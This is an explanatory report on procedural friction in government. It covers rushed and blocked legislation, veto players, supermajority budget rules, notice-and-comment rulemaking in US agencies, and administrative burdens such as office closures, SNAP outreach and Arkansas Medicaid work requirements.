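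President Roosevelt signed the order that led to internment 74 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Public demand for internment had grown in January 1942, after an official report said that there had been Japanese spies in Hawaii before the attack, though it did not accuse the Japanese American community of spying. Every member of Congress from the three West Coast states then urged the president to remove people of Japanese descent from strategic areas, and the army eventually removed more than 110,000. Because fear grew during those 74 days, a waiting period of a month or two would probably not have helped.

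Congress acted much faster on the Vietnam resolution, spending less than nine hours on it after President Lyndon Johnson reported attacks on two US destroyers. Both chambers relied on his administration's untruthful account of the incident, so the Senate's vote added little independent judgement. A second vote a year later would probably have gone the same way, because in March 1966 the Senate rejected a proposal to repeal the resolution by 92 votes to 5. Support collapsed only in 1967, as losses from the war mounted. Almost 60,000 US service members died in the war, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who helped plan it, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "terribly wrong".

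After September 11, congressional leaders negotiated the authorisation for military force directly with the White House, bypassing the usual committees. They refused its request for power to pre-empt any future terrorism, but the law they passed had no end date or geographical limit. Later administrations used it to justify force against groups that did not exist in 2001. It was also part of the legal basis for the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme, which a Senate committee later condemned. An expiry date would have forced Congress to vote again after the shock had faded, though legislators can end up renewing such laws out of habit.

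Near-unanimity does not always lead to bad policy. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Congress ended normal trade relations with Russia by a unanimous vote in the Senate and a vote of 420 to 3 in the House. Deeks and Eichensehr judge that the US response avoided the harms of the earlier cases. The Biden administration itself provided some restraint by resisting calls from senators of both parties to send warplanes early in the war. Disagreement also does not reliably prevent mistakes. Many people now consider the 2003 invasion of Iraq a disaster, although Congress debated it at length and the House approved it by only 296 to 133.

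In May 1946, the Senate did what Madison had hoped it would. President Harry Truman asked for power to draft striking railway workers into the army, and the House agreed the same day by 306 votes to 13. The Senate took several days and removed the power from the bill. But the strike had ended while Truman was still speaking to Congress, which made it easier for senators to refuse.

### Do more vetoes mean fewer laws?

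If veto players who disagree make policy harder to change, countries with more of them should pass fewer important laws. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested this on laws about working time and conditions in 15 Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties disagreed more passed fewer important laws. The study covered only 75 such laws, and when Tsebelis analysed each type of government separately, the result was statistically significant only for coalitions that needed every party for a majority.

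Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, collected about 5,600 economic and social reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. They also found that disagreement reduced reform only in coalitions that needed every party's votes. A minority government needs opposition votes, while an oversized coalition can outvote one of its own members, so the number of governing parties is a poor guide to who can block a law.

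Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly. This could mean that crises overcome harmful gridlock or that they lead to hasty laws, and counting reforms is not enough to tell which. Both studies mainly concern parties within governments, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a second chamber.

### Supermajorities for taxes and budgets

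By 2019, 16 US states required more than a simple majority of legislators to raise taxes. Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, explains that comparing taxes in states with and without such a rule is misleading, because voters who dislike taxes may both adopt the rule and elect legislators who would keep taxes low without it. After trying to account for this, Knight found that the rules did reduce taxes.

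Later studies disagree. Soomi Lee (2019) studied 47 states between 1960 and 2008 and found that taxes fell as a share of personal income after a state adopted a supermajority rule, but began returning to their old level after about 12 years. Lee found no evidence that legislatures evade the rules by charging fees instead, as critics often claim, since fees rose just as they did in states without such rules.

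Dongwon Lee, Borcherding and Kang (2014) found in *Public Spending and the Paradox of Supermajority Rule* that supermajority rules, though meant to restrain public spending, increased it. They argue that when legislators trade votes for projects in their districts, leaders who need more votes have to fund more projects. If each of 100 legislators wants $1 million for a local project, a budget that needs 51 votes requires $51 million in projects, while one that needs 67 votes requires $67 million.

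A supermajority rule can delay a law that the state needs every year. From 1933 to 2010, California's budget needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2010), the state had a budget in place by the start of the financial year only ten times between 1980 and mid-2010. ABC7 News reported that the 2010 budget was a record 100 days late. Without a budget, the state cannot make some payments on time, whereas blocking an ordinary bill leaves the existing law in place.

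The two-thirds rule may not have been the main cause of California's late budgets. Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2012), in *Late Budgets*, found that 23% of US state budgets were late between 1988 and 2007, mainly because of economic changes and divided government. California often had divided government, in which no party controls both the legislature and the governor's office. The Tax Policy Center reports that a 2012 study found no relationship between supermajority rules and late budgets, but warns that so few states have had such rules that their effects are hard to measure.

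In 2010, Californian voters lowered the threshold for passing a budget to a simple majority and stopped legislators' pay whenever they missed the 15 June deadline. Legislators have passed budgets on time since then, but it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Sacramento lawmakers aren't fooling anyone with California's budget charade* (2023) complains that they pass an outline to protect their pay and settle the details later. They did much the same in 2026, passing a budget on the deadline with several major disputes unresolved (EdSource, 2026).

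Late budgets also cost states money. In a later paper (summarised in University of Copenhagen, 2013), Andersen and his co-authors estimated that a 30-day delay cost a state about as much as a one-time rise of 0.1 percentage points in the extra interest investors demand on its bonds. States with enough cash in reserve avoided this cost.

### Parliaments with one chamber

New Zealand abolished its second chamber at the end of 1950, Denmark in 1953 and Sweden in 1971. Denmark and Sweden gave minorities in the remaining chamber other ways to slow legislation. In Denmark, a third of the members can send most kinds of bill to a referendum after parliament passes them, and voters rejected four land laws this way in 1963. In Sweden, ten members can ask for a year's delay to a bill that restricts certain rights, and only a five-sixths majority can override them.

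Swedish opposition parties used this power in 2011 to delay a bill requiring telecom companies to store customers' data. A European Union directive obliged Sweden to pass such a law. The delay gave opponents another year to object, but parliament then passed the bill, and the EU's highest court fined Sweden €3 million for being late. In 2014, the same court struck down the directive for violating privacy, so the opponents' objection turned out to have merit.

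New Zealand relies mainly on select committees, small groups of members who examine bills and hear from the public. But a government with a majority can put parliament into "urgency", which allows longer sitting days, removes the usual waits between a bill's stages, and can let the bill skip the committee, as RNZ's *Government passes adoption bill under urgency* (2025) explains. In May 2025, the government used urgency to pass a bill the day after it became public. The bill made it harder to bring claims that jobs done mostly by women are underpaid.

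Transparency International New Zealand's *Faster is not better* counted 156 relevant bills that the parliament elected in 2023 had passed by the end of June 2026. A fifth went from introduction to final passage without public consultation, and another fifth skipped or shortened some stages. Urgency affected 59% of the bills, including those passed during extended hours. That figure overstates how many bills lost scrutiny, because extended hours alone do not take away the public's chance to comment.

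Speed can be justified when notice would defeat a law's purpose, as when importers would stockpile cigarettes before a tax rise. It is harder to justify for a distant target. In December 2025, New Zealand's government used urgency to pass a bill that weakened the country's methane target for 2050, and RNZ (2025) saw no reason why that change was urgent. Geoffrey Palmer, a former Labour prime minister, said the government was using urgency to avoid committee scrutiny, but the government denied this.

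Abolishing the second chamber did not by itself cause this haste. The Spinoff's *More laws rushed through parliament under urgency than any term since 2008* reports that 17.4% of bills were passed under urgency in the parliament elected in 2023, compared with 15.5% under the previous Labour government and between 3.1% and 10% in the four parliaments before that. All six parliaments had a single chamber, so differences between governments must explain much of the variation. A second chamber controlled by other parties might still have rejected some of these bills, but the US Congress, which has two chambers, took only three days to authorise war in 2001.

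### Vetoes that stopped too much

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could use the liberum veto to end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. This first happened in 1652. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to block reforms that would have strengthened the country. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had already seized territory in 1772, and they divided up the rest by 1795. The country also had much stronger neighbours and a weak monarchy, so the veto was only one cause of its collapse.

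Buchanan and Tullock's model of voting thresholds treats such holdouts as a cost of unanimity, but a larger minority can also block a needed law for generations. The US House passed a bill against lynching in 1922, when white mobs were still murdering Black Americans with little fear of punishment. Southern senators stopped it with a filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote. The House passed similar bills in 1937 and 1940, and the Senate blocked those too. Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022. The Senate's delays did not provide useful time for reflection, because the senators who opposed these bills had already made up their minds.

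### A fast vote in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing fences, and all of them voted to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

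Members of the assembly could stop Yoon because they had a veto over martial law and could use it quickly. A compulsory wait before their vote, or a second chamber that also had to agree, would have given the troops more time to clear the building. The constitution required the cabinet to deliberate before Yoon declared martial law, but ministers met for about five minutes. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that this did not count as real deliberation. Prosecutors accused him of having planned martial law for months, so an overnight delay might not have changed his mind.

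A constitution can therefore make emergency powers hard to start and easy to stop. It could require a parliamentary vote within days to keep them in force, while letting a simple majority end them at any time. However, a majority may end an emergency measure too soon.

### Which decisions people remember

Deeks and Eichensehr chose their historical cases partly because the harm was clear and well documented. They did not try to list every frictionless decision or estimate how many went wrong. If Congress passed 200 laws almost unanimously and 10 turned out to be disasters, a study of three of those 10 would find only failures, even though the failure rate was 5%. To find out whether near-unanimity is a warning sign, researchers would need to compare that rate with the rate for laws that passed by narrow margins.

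Blocked bills are harder to judge than enacted laws because nobody sees what they would have done. A rash law that passes leaves victims, court cases and perhaps an official apology. When a chamber blocks one, as the Senate did in 1946, there is much less to remember, so second chambers look less useful than they are. But good bills that never pass are also easy to overlook, which makes vetoes look less harmful.

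Researchers could reduce this problem by randomly sampling bills that one chamber passed and the other rejected. For some of these bills, they could look for a similar law in another state or country and see whether it did good or harm, or whether legislators there soon repealed it.

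## Notice-and-comment rulemaking in the United States

Congress passed 68 laws in 2025, while US federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Most regulations do not go to a vote in Congress, so the main check on them is notice-and-comment, which requires an agency to publish its proposal and answer significant comments before issuing the final regulation.

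### The steps and their times

Congress adopted a short rulemaking procedure in 1946, and *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) describes how it grew. In the 1970s, federal courts began requiring agencies to disclose their evidence and respond to every important comment. Since 1981, most agencies have needed approval for major rules from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House. In 1996, Congress extended the delay before major rules take effect from the usual 30 days to 60.

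| Step | Time | Main kind of friction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | No limit; about 4 years on average for 90 environmental rules | Effort-cost |
| OIRA review of significant rules, before the proposal and again before the final rule | Officially up to 90 or 120 days, sometimes years | Independent-party |
| Comment period | The agency chooses, often a month or two | Clock-time |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | No limit | Effort-cost |
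| Wait between publication and effect | At least 30 days, or 60 for major rules | Clock-time |
| Court review, if somebody sues | No fixed limit | Independent-party |

The four-year figure comes from a study of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, which Pierce (2012) cites in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*.

Unlike commenters, OIRA and the courts can stop a rule. But OIRA is not very independent because it works for the same president who appoints the heads of most agencies. It is also small. Bagley reports that about four dozen employees review 415 to 831 significant actions a year, or roughly 9 to 17 each. Judges are more independent, but they consider a rule only if somebody with the right to sue challenges it.

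The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule about how the department makes rules, took effect 376 days after it was proposed. The department published the proposal on 16 May 2025 and accepted comments for 31 days. It published the final rule 315 days after comments closed, and the rule took effect 30 days later. The two fixed periods, for comments and before the rule took effect, made up only 61 days of the total. During the other 315, staff had to consider 18 comments, revise the text and get it approved, though the draft may also have sat idle for some of that time. AI drafting could shorten this stage, but not the fixed periods.

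### Do comments change rules?

The Transportation Department made several changes in response to those 18 comments. It agreed to publish the complaints it relies on when making rules, or a summary if there are too many. It refused to stop relying on complaints that it is still investigating, because commenters can now challenge the accuracy of those complaints. The changes were substantive, but most commenters supported the proposal, so this case is weak evidence that an agency listens to its opponents.

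*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the law professor Jason Webb Yackee and the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, used a larger sample, comparing almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made to more than 30 rules. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This could mean that businesses have too much influence, or that their comments contained more useful technical detail. Comparing comments with outcomes cannot easily separate the two explanations.

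Detailed comments can also mislead an agency. Bagley cites research by McGarity and Ruttenberg, who found that industry estimates of a rule's cost were usually too high, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The people a rule would protect often lack the money or expertise to correct such estimates. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million and produce $150 million in benefits. If companies put the cost at $300 million and nobody can show otherwise, the agency may drop a good rule.

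The procedure also gives agencies a reason not to change a proposed rule much. If the final rule differs too much from the proposal, a court can strike it down because the public had no chance to comment on the new version. An agency that learns a lot from comments may have to start the process again. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared notice-and-comment to Japanese kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that really happens elsewhere. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) quotes his view that officials who want outside opinions do not get them this way.

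If Elliott is right, comparing proposals with final rules understates the effect of the procedure. An official who expects hostile comments and a lawsuit may check the figures again, or call an outside expert, before publishing the proposal. Errors that officials fix at this stage appear in neither document, so researchers who count changes will miss them.

### Does procedure stop agencies from acting?

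In 1992, the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" since the mid-1970s. He mainly blamed the courts, because agencies had to assemble enormous records and write explanations that could survive a hostile judge. As a result, he said, agencies issued fewer rules, took longer over them, abandoned more proposals and used less suitable methods in place of rulemaking. The federal car safety agency is a standard example. It lost six of 12 court cases about its rules but only one about recalls, and it largely gave up writing new rules in favour of recalling defective cars.

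Yackee and Yackee tested the argument on 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990. The department's work ranges from mining to endangered species, and its main agencies existed throughout the period.

| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | about 89% | about 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
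| Final rules issued within a year of the proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department's yearly output of rules rose by more than half between the two periods. Rules took longer, as McGarity predicted, but only 17 took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee also found no general rise in rules that the department published without taking comments. They suggest that part of the delay may have been worthwhile because the longer documents gave the public a much fuller explanation. In 1959, the Park Service could dismiss all objections to a rule in one sentence without saying what they were.

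Harder subjects explain some of the delay. After Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide which species to protect, often on complex scientific evidence. It finished slightly less than 60% of its rules on protecting species within a year, compared with almost all of its other rules.

Other studies also found little sign of general paralysis. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, an earlier paper by Yackee and Yackee, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and largely rejected the ossification thesis. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, describes two more. In a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, Kerwin and Furlong found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. In 2000, Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back and concluded that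 these decisions did not significantly keep agencies from reaching their goals.

Pierce, who had long accepted McGarity's thesis, replied that these averages hide the problem. Most rules are routine, and nobody disputes that agencies can issue them quickly. The thesis concerns roughly 100 rules a year with large economic effects. If 95 rules take one year each and the five most important take eight years each, the average is only 1.35 years.

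Pierce also objected that Yackee and Yackee measured only the time after a rule was proposed. In the study of 90 EPA rules, the agency spent about four years preparing a proposal and another 1.5 years finishing the rule, so Yackee and Yackee's method would have missed almost three-quarters of the time. Pierce used this ratio to suggest that most Interior rules took six to eight years. That goes too far, because the EPA rules set standards for toxic air pollution, which probably need much more preparation than a typical park regulation. Even at the EPA's ratio, a rule finished one year after its proposal would have taken less than four years in total.

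Bagley adds that a count of rules is a poor measure of their strength, since an agency afraid of lawsuits may issue several weak rules instead of one strict one. New technology should also lead to more rules over time, so a rising total could still be lower than it would have been with less procedure.

None of these tests can count the rules that agencies never proposed. Interior's steady success rate of nearly 90% could mean that procedure did little harm, or that officials proposed only what they expected to finish. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge this gap. Their later article, *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016), offers a more promising starting point. It links 40 years of federal laws to the rules that agencies issued under them, so researchers can look for cases in which Congress authorised a rule and none appeared. But a missing rule is not necessarily a failure, because an agency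 may have good reasons not to use a power.

The evidence suggests that notice-and-comment has not halted rulemaking in general. Five years or more of work is a serious burden for the most expensive rules, but nobody has measured how many useful or bad rules it has prevented.

### Ways to avoid prior comment

An agency can skip the proposal for good cause. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that the attorney general's original manual on the law gave an immediate threat to safety as an example.

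Agencies often issue rules in one of two special forms. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. This suits emergencies, but objectors have to try to undo a rule that is already in effect. A direct final rule takes effect on a later date unless somebody sends a significant objection, in which case the agency withdraws it and normally starts again with a proposal. This suits changes that nobody is likely to oppose, because one serious objection is meant to restore the full procedure.

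Agencies often skip the proposal. They did so for 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. Not all of these rules relied on good cause, since the law also exempts areas such as military affairs, grants and public property. Many agencies take comments in exempt areas anyway, but they can stop. In 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services dropped a long-standing promise to take comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts.

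Agencies have recently made some large changes through interim final and direct final rules. In 2025, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality used an interim final rule to abolish its regulations, which had guided other agencies' environmental reviews for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a direct final rule to extend its approvals of reactor designs from 15 years to 40.

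### Repealing rules without comment

Repealing a rule normally requires the same procedure as issuing one. In April 2025, a presidential memorandum (White House, 2025) directed agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allows. The stated reasons, both based on the exception's wording, were that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest and that comments are unnecessary if a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal anyway.

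The second reason is convincing only if the rule is clearly unlawful. White House guidance, quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules*, lets the agency decide this based on its current view. The foundation, a free-market group, objects that agencies should use the exception only in the rarest circumstances. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the campaign may succeed in court, partly because of *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But *Loper Bright* also supports the opposite conclusion, because if an agency's reading of the law no longer settles the matter, commenters might show that the agency is wrong about its own rule.

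In October 2025, OIRA also shortened its review of repeals. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the maximum review time fell from 120 days to 28 for repeals that rest on a factual record, and to 14 for repeals of rules an agency considers facially unlawful. Repeals of supposedly unlawful rules can therefore skip public comment and get only a brief independent check. Susan Dudley, the center's director and a former head of OIRA, warned that faster review would mean less rigorous analysis and less accountability.

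### Do hurried rules lose in court?

Bagley cites research showing that about one in three court challenges to agency actions succeeds. Agencies in the first Trump administration did much worse. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, found that they lost, or withdrew the action after being sued, in roughly four out of five challenges. Some of these agencies had suspended earlier rules without taking comments. But the count also includes actions that went through the full procedure, and an administration that hurries may also adopt policies that are harder to defend legally, so the gap can't be attributed to haste alone.

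Recent rulings show that skipping comment is risky for either party:

- In June 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that the judge objected to the lack of notice and comment but also found the fee to be an unlawful tax, so comments alone would not have saved it. Another court had earlier upheld the fee.
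- In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against a direct final rule on cooking appliances, including gas stoves, from the Biden administration. The judges criticised the administration for using this form to avoid a public controversy.

Neither case concerned a repeal under the April 2025 memorandum, so they do not settle whether its use of good cause is lawful.

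A small shortcut can also invalidate a rule even if the agency otherwise followed the procedure. In February 2026, an opinion in another Fifth Circuit (2026) case concluded that the court had to strike down an entire Transportation Department rule because of a notice-and-comment defect involving one study, which the department had used to justify its estimate of costs and benefits.

An agency that completes notice and comment quickly does not always lose in court. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed changes to health insurance marketplaces in March 2025 and finalized them in June. When 21 states sued, the court refused to block the rule during the case. In August 2026, Judge Gorton (2026) ruled partly for the states and partly for the government. Researchers would need to compare fast and slow rules on similar subjects, including rules that nobody challenged, to find out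 how much haste matters.

Agencies may soon face a smaller penalty for skipping public comment. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down a rule for everyone. If judges can protect only the people who sue, an agency that loses in court could still apply a rule it issued without comment to everyone else.

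### Whom the procedure protects

Bagley argues that lawyers treat procedure as a source of legitimacy without considering its drawbacks. Each added step may seem reasonable, but a few overworked managers have to handle all of them, so even a minor requirement can delay several projects. Opponents can use the delay to lobby until an election or a change of leadership ends the agency's chance to act. The threat of a lawsuit also leads officials to weaken rules or spend years preparing to defend them, even when the rules never reach a court.

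Bagley argues that these burdens slow the creation of protections more than their removal. An agency that wants a strict new rule has to complete every step, while one that dislikes an existing rule can stop enforcing it, and courts rarely intervene. A company that would have to pay for a rule can usually sue, but people who would face a slightly higher risk without it often cannot. Procedure therefore favours those who want less regulation, even when the text of the law treats both sides equally.

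The main reply is that procedure also slows hasty repeal. Bagley concedes that courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration from suspending rules without following the required steps, but believes procedure still favours deregulation overall. Events since 2025 have strengthened the reply. In December 2025, a federal court struck down an indefinite pause on approvals for wind energy projects, and the government dropped its appeal in June 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Court Vacates Wind Energy Authorization Pause*. The EPA also asked an appeals court to strike down its own 2024 limits on soot, which would have removed them without a new rulemaking. The court refused, as King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*.

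These cases do not rebut Bagley's point about enforcement. A court can keep the soot limits in law, but it has little power to make the EPA inspect factories. The cases also do not show that every existing step is necessary. Legislators could keep the requirement to publish a proposal and answer objections while removing some of the analyses and reviews that Congress and presidents added later.

The Transportation Department's 2026 rule adds steps to the process for issuing expensive regulations. If a regulation would cost the economy at least $100 million a year, the department must now give the public an extra round of comment, either before or after the proposal. The procedures for its costliest regulations also include formal hearings. Some commenters warned that the added steps would delay safety rules. The department replied that any delay would be minimal and that better rules would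 make up for it. In 2021, it had abolished similar procedures, partly because they could slow important work.

The thresholds depend on costs and job losses, not on how many people a decision could harm. A new rule that cost companies $200 million a year and prevented injuries costing the public $300 million would have to go through the extra steps. Repealing the same rule could avoid those steps if the department does not count the resulting injuries as a cost to the economy.

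## How to tell protective friction from obstructive paperwork

A federal agency has lawyers and full-time staff to get it through a long procedure. Someone applying for disability benefits usually has neither, and a long queue or a confusing form may lead them to give up on money the law entitles them to.

The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein use "sludge" to mean friction that makes it harder for people to get what would make them better off by their own judgement. Taken literally, this definition includes useful waiting periods, since a gun buyer with a settled, harmless plan gains nothing from the delay. The term is more useful if it covers only friction whose protective benefit doesn't justify its burden, though someone then has to weigh the two.

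Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, describe three kinds of burden in their book *Administrative Burden* (2018). Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, journeys and queues. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control from having to satisfy an official. Shortening a form reduces compliance costs but doesn't help people who have never heard of the programme or are ashamed to apply.

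### The argument for hassle

Some economists think hassle can direct help to the people who need it most. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that people who could earn more than the benefit in the time it takes to apply will not bother. Suppose a benefit worth $200 requires five hours of queueing. Someone who could earn $10 an hour gives up $50 and applies, while someone who could earn $50 an hour would give up $250 and stays away. The queue wastes applicants' time, but it lets the government reach poorer people without checking how much each applicant could earn.

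The argument depends on the kind of hassle. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that the same model gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort that low earners find harder. If a complicated form takes the well-paid person two hours and the low-paid person 25, it costs them $100 and $250 of their time, respectively, so only the well-paid person applies.

### When a Social Security office closes

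Deshpande and Li tested the argument on 118 local offices that the US Social Security Administration had closed since 2000. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decisions. The agency tended to close offices in areas with fewer applications, so a comparison with the rest of the country could be misleading. Deshpande and Li instead compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs more than two years later, because the timing of the closures looked effectively random.

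Applications fell by 10% after a closure, and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. Each zip code had about 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer successful ones per quarter. Roughly 80% of the people deterred from applying would have qualified, compared with about 55% of applicants in the comparison areas. This estimate assumes the closures did not weaken the remaining applications, for example by leaving applicants with less help with their medical records.

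| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Applicants whom officials never approve | 5% |
| Applicants who succeed only on appeal | 34% |
| Applicants who succeed at once but may recover | 17% |
| Applicants who succeed at once and are unlikely to recover | 3% |
| People who did not finish high school | 14% |
| High school graduates | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |

People with the most severe disabilities mostly kept applying. The closures had the largest effect on people with moderately severe conditions and discouraged poorer and less educated people more than others. This is the reverse of what Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument predicts.

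Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to longer drives, 54% to crowding at neighbouring offices, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. The average walk-in wait rose by only about five minutes, and offices took 3.4 days longer to process an application, so delays that look minor to an administrator can accompany a large loss of applicants.

By one estimate, the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, or $1.2 billion overall. That estimate is based on the government's current standard for who deserves benefits. If only the most severely disabled people should qualify, the closures did more good than harm. People who agree on the data can therefore disagree about whether a hassle is obstructive if they differ on who should qualify.

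### Letters and phone calls about food assistance

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment in Pennsylvania that gave Nichols and Zeckhauser more support. It covered about 30,000 people aged 60 and over who probably qualified for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but were not enrolled. The experiment randomly divided them into three equal groups. The first got a letter, and usually a reminder, saying that they were likely to qualify. The second got the same information and a number to call for help with the application and documents. The third got nothing.

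After nine months, 6% of the people who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got information and 18% of those who also got an offer of help. Information added five percentage points by making the program easier to learn about, and the offer of help added another seven by making the requirements easier to meet. The help cost about $60 for each extra person who enrolled, while average benefits for older people were about $1,500 a year.

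The people who enrolled because of the letters or the help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either. The usual obstacles had therefore been keeping out less needy people, as the ordeal argument predicts, but these people still qualified. About 75% of applications succeeded in all three groups, so the help did not raise the share that failed.

The roughly 70% of people who never responded to the letters seemed needier than those who called. Phone help is useless to someone who doesn't open the letter. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also infer that needier people underestimate the benefits of applying more than others do. If so, many stay away by mistake, and the fact that an obstacle deters them is weak evidence of how much they need the money.

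Deshpande and Li cite another result in favour of ordeals, from a field experiment in Indonesia by Alatas and colleagues. Requiring people to apply for a welfare programme in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, disproportionately screened out richer households. Since hassle can screen out either the less needy or the more needy, an agency that defends a form as a way of targeting help needs to find out who gives up.

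### Reporting work in Arkansas

In June 2018, Arkansas began requiring some people aged 30 to 49 on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to spend 80 hours a month on work, job training or community service. The state exempted groups such as pregnant women and people with disabilities. It excused people from reporting if existing records showed that they were working enough or exempt, but everyone else had to report online every month. Anyone who failed to comply or report for three months in a year lost coverage. By December, the state had removed nearly 17,000 people, and a federal judge halted the requirement the following March.

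In *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), Sommers, Goldman and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states and compared their answers with those from a 2016 survey. They measured how much more coverage had changed among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 than among other Arkansans, then subtracted the same difference in the other states. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone in Arkansas or for that age group in every state.

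By this estimate, the share of people with Medicaid or a plan from the public insurance marketplace fell by 13.2 percentage points, and the share without insurance rose by 7.1 points. Employment did not change significantly, and it had little room to change because nearly 97% of the target age group already met the requirement or should have been exempt before it began.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Only 14% of the people whom the researchers contacted completed the survey, and the data are compatible with a fall in coverage of anywhere from 3 to 23 points. But people's answers also suggest that paperwork was the main problem:

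- A third of the people in the age group who had coverage had heard nothing about the policy.
- Only about half of those whom the state had told to report did so regularly.
- The most common reason for not reporting was a belief that they did not meet the requirement. All 22 people who gave this reason did meet it, judging by their other answers.
- About a third of those who did not report lacked internet access.

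With so few people out of compliance, even a modest rate of missed forms does more harm than the check can prevent. Among 1,000 people like these, a perfect check would find about 33 who did not comply. If 5% of the other 967 miss a required report, about 48 people lose coverage by mistake.

A follow-up survey in late 2019, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, found no gain in employment over 18 months. Most of the coverage losses were reversed after the court order. But among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, 56% had delayed care because of the cost, and half had serious problems paying off medical debt.

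### Leaving a subscription and pausing before a post

A company can profit directly from sludge. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and then made cancelling difficult. According to the complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide an easy way to cancel.

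The FTC had already tried to ban this practice across the economy. Its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The law requires this analysis for rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. A procedure meant to protect the public from bad rules therefore also preserved sludge, although the judges did not defend difficult cancellations.

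In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue that the law should require some digital friction. Their examples include a delay before a social media post appears, and a question that tests whether users understand what they are agreeing to. They compare such measures to speed bumps, which reduce pedestrian injuries but can delay ambulances.

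Friction can favour a company. On some iPhone settings, one tap turned location tracking on, but turning it off required a tap, a warning and a second tap on red text. Comparing the effort in each direction is a quick way to spot sludge. Unequal effort can also protect people, though, as when Brazilian bank customers have to wait a day to raise their night-time transfer limit. The important question is whether the harder direction is riskier for the customer.

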